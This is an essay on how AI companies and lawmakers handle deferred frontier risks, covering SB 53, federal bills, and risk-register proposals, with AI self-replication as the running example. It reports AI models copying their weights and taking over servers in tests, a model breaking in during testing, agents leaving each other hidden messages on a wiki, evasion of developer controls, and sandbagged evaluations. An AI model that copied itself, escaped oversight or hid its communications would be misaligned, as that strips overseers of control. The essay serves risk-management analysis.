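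Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines they can detect, works on better detectors, and allows for mines they still can't detect. They find that most frameworks try to avoid detectable risks, some begin to improve detection, and hardly any allow for risks that remain undetectable.

In their view, a company should estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that its tests miss one, and the chance that its safeguards don't work. Suppose, for illustration, that each chance is 10% for some capability, given that the earlier steps went well. The chance that the capability gets through is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A company that considered only its safeguards would report 10%, so a framework can be accurate about each danger it covers and still understate the total.

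Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the risk from highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. The same policy required a convincing case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. They point out that these statements are inconsistent. A company could leave persuasion out if it had good evidence that the risk was below some stated level, but not understanding the risk isn't evidence that it is low.

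This criticism applies to much deferral in practice, and it doesn't depend on their much more pessimistic view that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster. Their remedy is less convincing. They want companies to publish a number for every source of risk, including unknown ones, and to revise it as they learn. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such a number is a guess, and that putting it in an official document makes it look like a measurement. A company may omit the number because it shares that doubt, so the omission alone doesn't prove overconfidence. The company could still record which risks it has not assessed and why, without giving a number.

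Others defend giving companies room to choose their methods. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may write ineffective rules into law if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, disclose what they do and what they find. Governments can then check the companies' claims and write better laws.

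Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, similarly said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", in a statement collected by Capitol Releases in support of one of the federal bills. He wanted competing independent verifiers instead. The history of self-replication partly supports his view, because a detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have missed small models on household devices.

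Letting a company choose how to test for a danger is easier to defend than letting it choose whether to ever look at the danger again. A law can leave the choice of test to the company and still set a date for repeating it. Checking is also the weaker half of SB 53, because the act gives no official the power to test a model. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents. They also report that hypothetical risks, including models breaking into outside databases, became documented concerns in the year after the act passed.

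### What the federal proposals would change

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a draft from that summer, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years.

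| Proposal | Status | Who evaluates models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December | Independent organisations | Refuse approval for a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government staff inside the companies | Set safety standards, block models and limit the growth of capabilities |

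The FRONTIER Act would do the least about a risk that is not yet likely. The original July version required independent audits and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so officials would probably learn of some risks early. But an official who wanted to block a model over a remote danger could cite no binding standard, and the developer would have a strong argument that the danger was speculative.

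Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, would reverse the burden of proof by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could withhold approval while a severe risk remained unresolved, as aviation regulators do. How often it did so would depend on the criteria for approval. A regulator that demanded evidence of likely harm before refusing would approve nearly everything. The requirement applies at release, so on its own it would not have prevented OpenAI's July break-in, which happened during testing.

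The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would have government evaluators test models before companies used them even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Officials could use these powers without showing that any particular catastrophe was likely. This makes the powers well suited to a fast-growing risk, but officials could also slow useful work for years because of a danger that never appears.

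Most of the act would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main powers would start in September 2028, and a risk that doubled every six months would be eight times as large by then. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards. In the meantime, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these orders as a response to "a serious and immediate danger", so until the main powers started, the government could do little about a danger that was not yet immediate.

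The White House has moved faster, but with voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose auditors before the standards are set.

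An auditor could be very useful for deferred risks if the standards require a written list of them and a check that the reviews took place. That would address the gap in internal checking that Stelling and colleagues found. But the accord is not a law, and an auditor's finding alone would not give officials the power to stop a model.

Anthropic has reportedly offered lawmakers a draft bill. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, the draft would let the government seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department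 within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending models under the framework and override some state rules on disclosure and incident reports.

The amounts are the same as California's, but "imminent" replaces "material". A severe risk that is unlikely this year could be material but could hardly be imminent. The stricter word is defensible because a court order can shut down a company's main product, and judges normally want strong evidence before allowing that. But suspension works only while the developer still controls the model. An order to the developer comes too late if the model has already copied itself to outside servers or thieves have taken its weights.

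Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without waiting for danger to become imminent. Under the reported draft, the Commerce Department could not have obtained an order against a less careful company on the same evidence.

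## Proposals for reviewing deferred AI risks

European and American laws now require large developers to review their risk assessments, but mostly let them decide which results would oblige them to act. Researchers have proposed ways to make that decision in advance. If a company had deferred further work on self-replication, for example, each of five proposals would change what the company wrote in its risk register, but each would leave something out.

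### Pairing an indicator with a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. It then chooses a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, as a proxy for the danger, and a key control indicator to measure how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level and the control indicator is below the matching level, development must stop until the control indicator reaches it.

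In one fictional example, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

Any two of the three figures determine the third. In the earlier illustration, the yearly chance of a disaster was 0.1% multiplied by the rate at which a model installs a working copy of itself. Suppose the company will tolerate a yearly chance of 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

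| Model's success rate | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.016% | None |
| 20% | 0.02% | None, but this is the limit |
| 50% | 0.05% | 60% |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.081% | 75% |

The company could have deferred the risk while its best model performed like Opus 4.5. Three months later, with a model like Opus 4.6, it would have needed safeguards that stop three-quarters of attempts. Safeguards can take much longer than three months to build, so Campos and colleagues want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, using forecasts of what the new model will be able to do.

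The company could measure its safeguards by staging fake transfers of model weights and counting how many its monitors catch. If they catch 18 out of 20, the score is 90%, which is above 75%, but with so few drills the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. Catching 54 out of 60 gives the same score but raises the low end to about 79%. The register should therefore record the number of drills beside the percentage.

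The risk indicator needs as much care. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) builds one for self-replication from success rates on smaller tasks, such as retrieving weights, copying files between machines and deploying the copy. The result depends heavily on how an analyst combines these rates. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, Opus 4 took over the server in every run, copied the weights in 22% of runs, and got the copy working in 25% of the runs where it had copied the weights. These three rates average 49%, but the model completed the whole chain in only 6% of runs. For Opus 4.6 the average is 93%. A company tracking the average would have seen it less than double between the two models, while the success rate on the whole chain rose about fourteenfold.

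A score of 81% on the test against a poorly defended server leaves little room to show improvement, so the company should have a harder test ready. Developers can also inflate scores by training on a test, or depress them by making only a half-hearted attempt to find out what the model can do. Campos and colleagues want independent outsiders to check the tests and run their own.

A more serious weakness is that the success rate covers only one step of the scenario. Zhou and Freeman changed the likely supply of suitable machines when they ran a model on television boxes. If that raised the chance of finding enough machines from 5% to 50%, the company would have to stop 97.5% of attempts instead of 75%, but its indicator would not have changed. Campos and colleagues do ask for indicators of conditions outside the company, and one here could be the cheapest device that can run a working copy.

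The indicator also measures ability, not inclination. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of inclination. An automated process keeps shutting down an agent's services to reclaim resources, and researchers watch whether the agent copies itself. Air and colleagues note that models have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, but typically when something specific in the situation prompted it. A single unprompted attempt in ordinary use would matter more than a few extra points on the ability test.

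Campos and colleagues suggest a register that gives each risk a named owner, an estimate before and after safeguards, its indicators, and an action plan with deadlines. They don't suggest a field for the next review date, because they expect the company to keep the register continuously up to date. A busy team could take that as permission never to schedule a review. They are stricter about excluding known risks, which a company may do only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The company must also document why.

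AI companies already use part of this scheme when they pair capability thresholds with safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found that they mostly have not set a risk tolerance. Without one, nobody can check whether the safeguards are strong enough for the threshold.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also start from a tolerable level of risk, but they trust risk estimates less. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The company maps the path to that harm, works out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that limit, and makes that its capability threshold. It then relies mainly on the capability threshold, because it can test an ability much more easily than it can estimate the chance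 of a catastrophe. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

For the invented company, a tolerance of 0.02% gives a capability threshold of 20%. That threshold depends on three guesses: how likely it is that somebody launches a serious attempt, that the attempt finds enough machines, and that the copies outrun the defenders. Suppose each guess could be off by a factor of three. If all three are too low, the right threshold is 0.7%, which even Opus 4 had passed. If all three are too high, the risk would stay within the tolerance even for a model that always succeeded. Independent errors tend to cancel in part, but the threshold could still be anywhere from about 3% to a level that no model can reach.

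Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They also warn that the thresholds may reward artificially low estimates. An owner who wanted to avoid paying for safeguards could lower the estimated chance of finding enough machines from 5% to 1%. This would raise the threshold from 20% to 100%, and nobody could prove the 1% estimate wrong.

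Outside review may catch some mistaken estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers altered three estimates in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the reasoning behind them to match, and warned an expert reviewer that some values might be false. In all three cases, the expert's comments leaned towards the original estimate. The trial was tiny, though, and ransomware is easier to review than risks with few precedents, because reviewers can draw on many past attacks.

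There is a good argument for setting a limit early, even though the numbers are unreliable. A company without one can see an alarming result and then decide it was acceptable all along. Koessler and colleagues count protection against such motivated reasoning among the main benefits of setting a limit.

The company could also choose a trigger that doesn't depend on the three guesses. If everything else stays the same, doubling the success rate doubles the risk, whatever the starting point. A rule to reassess after every doubling would have required reviews for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The first rise, from two successes to six in about the same number of runs, could have been luck, but an unnecessary review would do little harm.

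In 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on how likely or severe a harm they would accept. The main thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 still describe what a model can do, rather than how much risk the companies would accept.

### Looking for pathways before ranking them

A company can set its thresholds carefully and still have the wrong scenario. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) puts the search for scenarios first. Rasmussen's team applied probabilistic risk assessment to reactors, whose pumps and valves have known failure rates. An AI model has no comparable list of parts, so assessors work through a list of the system's characteristics: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of the world it could affect.

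In a bottleneck analysis, assessors take one characteristic at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level and hold the others fixed. For access to hardware, they would ask what a model could do if almost any device could run it. They would then consider household devices without anyone having to run the experiment first.

Assessors then trace paths forward from a capability and backward from a harm. Working forward, they might start with a model that can install software on other machines and ask what it could damage. Working backward, they might start with hospitals losing their networks for a week. Copies of the model would have to survive that long, so they would need many machines that nobody monitors closely, and the model would have to be small enough to run on them. This path doesn't require anyone to steal a frontier company's weights. It is much easier to find now that Zhou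 and Freeman have tested part of it, and assessors using this method in 2023 might still have missed it.

Assessors rank the scenarios only after this search, using six levels of severity and nine bands of likelihood that run from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. The bands are deliberately coarse, which is a sensible way to avoid false precision. Assessors may be able to agree on "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000" when they could not agree on an exact figure such as 0.08%.

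For each group of characteristics, the summary shows the highest risk level that assessors gave to any scenario. This keeps a severe scenario from being averaged with milder ones, but it can understate the total risk because it doesn't add scenarios together. Four versions of self-replication with a 0.5% chance each would appear as 0.5%, although the combined risk is about 2%. The summary can also overstate risk, because the highest estimate stands if team members still disagree after discussing their reasons.

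In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize companies for publishing capability scores as though they were estimates of risk, when a score is only one of the inputs. They add that existing estimates tend to neglect how the steps in a scenario depend on each other. In the running example, the thirteenfold rise came from the installation step alone. If the same skills also tripled a model's chance of finding enough machines, the total would rise about fortyfold.

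This method adds information to the register that thresholds don't provide. The entry would list several scenarios, the assumptions behind each and how much the estimate depends on them. Wisakanto and colleagues also want companies to define triggers for reassessment, such as a major model update, a new exploit or a scheduled date, and to name someone who must start the next assessment.

Wisakanto and colleagues concede that their method needs scarce expertise and may cost too much for organisations with little capacity. They offer shallower versions that one person can complete, though they strongly recommend a team. A ten-person company building on somebody else's model could reasonably do the shallowest version and borrow scenarios from the model's developer, if the developer publishes them. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, their tool was an early spreadsheet in initial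 user testing.

### Keeping account of postponed safety work

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts they will have to fix later. *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) extends the idea to what it would take to close the gaps between an AI system's current safety approach and the one it needs. Companies would keep a register of "debt cards", each linking a safety claim to the evidence for it and the company's decisions.

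On one card, the invented company might claim that a model in a hacking test can't reach the internet. The card would cite an engineer's inspection of the network in June as evidence, and record the decision to continue testing and build a stronger barrier next year. OpenAI and Anthropic each relied on a claim like this in 2026 and found it was false. Wallich and Douglas want companies to assess in advance how their evidence will degrade. For example, the June inspection would be weak evidence if someone changed the network in August.

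Delay can make the repair more work. Suppose the company has five test environments and an engineer needs two weeks to secure each one, or ten weeks in total. If the number of environments doubles every six months, then after a year and a half securing them all will take 80 weeks, and by then many other teams may depend on the old setup.

Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt. A model's capabilities and uses change unpredictably. Attackers, or the AI systems themselves, may exploit a safety gap. Most of the harm falls on third parties, so the company doesn't bear all the consequences of its delay. And closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem.

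The lead-time formula assumes that a company knows how long its safeguards take to build. The company can estimate how long it would take to isolate a test machine, but nobody knows how long it would take to develop a reliable way to find and remove thousands of escaped copies of an AI system. The company would have to enter that lead time as "unknown", which a cautious manager would take as a reason to start the research now.

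The comparison with debt can also mislead, because waiting sometimes makes safety work cheaper or better targeted. Each card should therefore record whether delay is likely to raise or lower the cost of that work.

Reviewing the cards could itself become a burden. If a company has 200 cards and spends two hours on each every quarter, the reviews take 1,600 hours a year, close to one person's full-time job. People doing that much repetitive checking will start to skim. Anthropic found that quarterly evaluations made its teams rush. A company with 200 cards could instead review each one once a year, which takes 400 hours, and return to a card sooner only when the evidence behind it changes.

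A register of safety claims will miss any danger the company has never made a claim about. The invented company has a card for its test environments but probably none for a stranger's model on a TV box. The register is a proposal from a position paper and has not yet been put into practice.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, point out that American insurers already estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the losses from very large attacks. In a yearly "data call", the Treasury now describes an invented attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. All but the smallest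 insurers in the programme have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% do.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. The insurers estimate the total damage and how much they and the government would each pay. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion.

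Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI. For example, the Treasury might describe a small self-replicating model that starts spreading between household devices in Ohio in March. Six days later it is running on 400,000 devices, and their traffic knocks 30 hospitals offline for five days. Insurers would have to estimate the cost of cancelled operations, lost income and claims from injured patients. Suppose their estimate is $8 billion.

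That figure would improve the company's register, which so far describes severity only in words. But the terrorism exercise requires estimates of losses, not probabilities, so it provides neither an indicator nor a trigger. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version, in which one group writes the scenarios and underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and the damage. At a yearly probability of 0.08%, the $8 billion loss becomes an expected loss of $6.4 million a year. If the probability is as uncertain as the earlier calculation suggested, the expected loss could be anywhere from roughly $1 million to $43 million a year. A safeguard that prevents most of the loss would be worth buying anywhere in that range if it cost $500,000 a year, but only near the top of the range if it cost $20 million a year.

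Some people worry that official disaster stories would encourage panic. Carpenter and colleagues reply that underwriting gives less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. This reply is persuasive for the fuller version of the proposal, but much less so for a copy of the terrorism exercise, because insurers who price an event without judging its likelihood have no way to mark it as far-fetched.

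Insurers' losses may also be a poor measure of harm. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI. If they exclude AI incidents from their policies, their losses from the Ohio scenario will shrink while the damage to the hospitals stays the same. The Treasury would therefore have to ask about total damage, insured or not. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity.

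The exercise would cost small AI developers nothing, since the government and insurers would do the work. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. The Treasury has already run 11 data calls, but only for terrorism. RAND has held war games about loss of control, though Carpenter and colleagues say existing games don't produce systematic estimates of the losses.

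### The register entry

A company that used all five proposals might write the following entry on 1 December 2026. The experimental results are real, and everything else is invented.

| Field | Entry | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of security, by name; the chief risk officer checks the work | Indicators |
| Scenarios | A: a company model escapes from a test. B: a small public model spreads between household devices | Pathway search |
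| Evidence | Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs against poorly defended servers. UK government testers reported no spontaneous attempts | Indicators |
| Estimated risk | 0.08% a year before safeguards, plausibly 0.01% to 0.5% | Risk thresholds |
| Loss if it happens | $8 billion for scenario B | Disaster pricing |
| Indicators | Success rate against a well-defended network; cheapest device that runs a working copy | Indicators |
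| Safeguards | Monitors caught 54 of 60 staged transfers; the minimum is 75% | Indicators |
| Triggers | Any model succeeds in 10% of attempts on the defended network; a success rate doubles; a model makes one unprompted attempt; monitors fall below 75% | Indicators and risk thresholds |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, and before every release | Pathway search |
| Time to build | Nine months to isolate all test machines; unknown for removing escaped copies | Safety debt |
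| Decision | A: no further safeguards while the monitors meet the minimum. B: deferred, because the company can't treat it alone | Safety debt |

The 10% trigger comes from the lead-time formula. Suppose the company needs isolated test machines by the time a model succeeds in 40% of attempts on the defended network. The machines take nine months to build, and up to three months can pass between reviews, so the trigger has to be set a year ahead. If the success rate doubles every six months, it will be a quarter of 40%, or 10%, at that point.

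If the success rate instead rose as fast as it did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, about fivefold in three months, work on the safeguards would have to start while the rate was still below 0.1%. A test with 36 runs can't measure a rate that low, so no trigger based on that test would give enough warning. The company would have to build the safeguards before seeing any sign of success, or be ready to hold back a finished model for most of a year.

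In Scenario B, the owner can monitor the danger but do little about it. Only governments, device makers and internet providers could organise a response across millions of homes, so sending them the entry may be the most useful thing the company can do.

Some dangers would have no entry because nobody had thought of them. *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Repeated scenario writing moves some from the third group into the second, but can't empty the third. Wisakanto and colleagues admit the same limit, and add that examples in a workbook may steer assessors towards familiar dangers. OpenAI's agents left each other messages on a German wiki, a possibility that a team working from a list of known risks could easily have missed.

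Campos and colleagues propose that staff and outsiders test each model without a list of risks to look for, with enough time, expertise and access to follow up anything strange. A company can't put a risk that nobody has thought of in its risk register, but it can enter the search for such risks, with an owner, a budget and a date.
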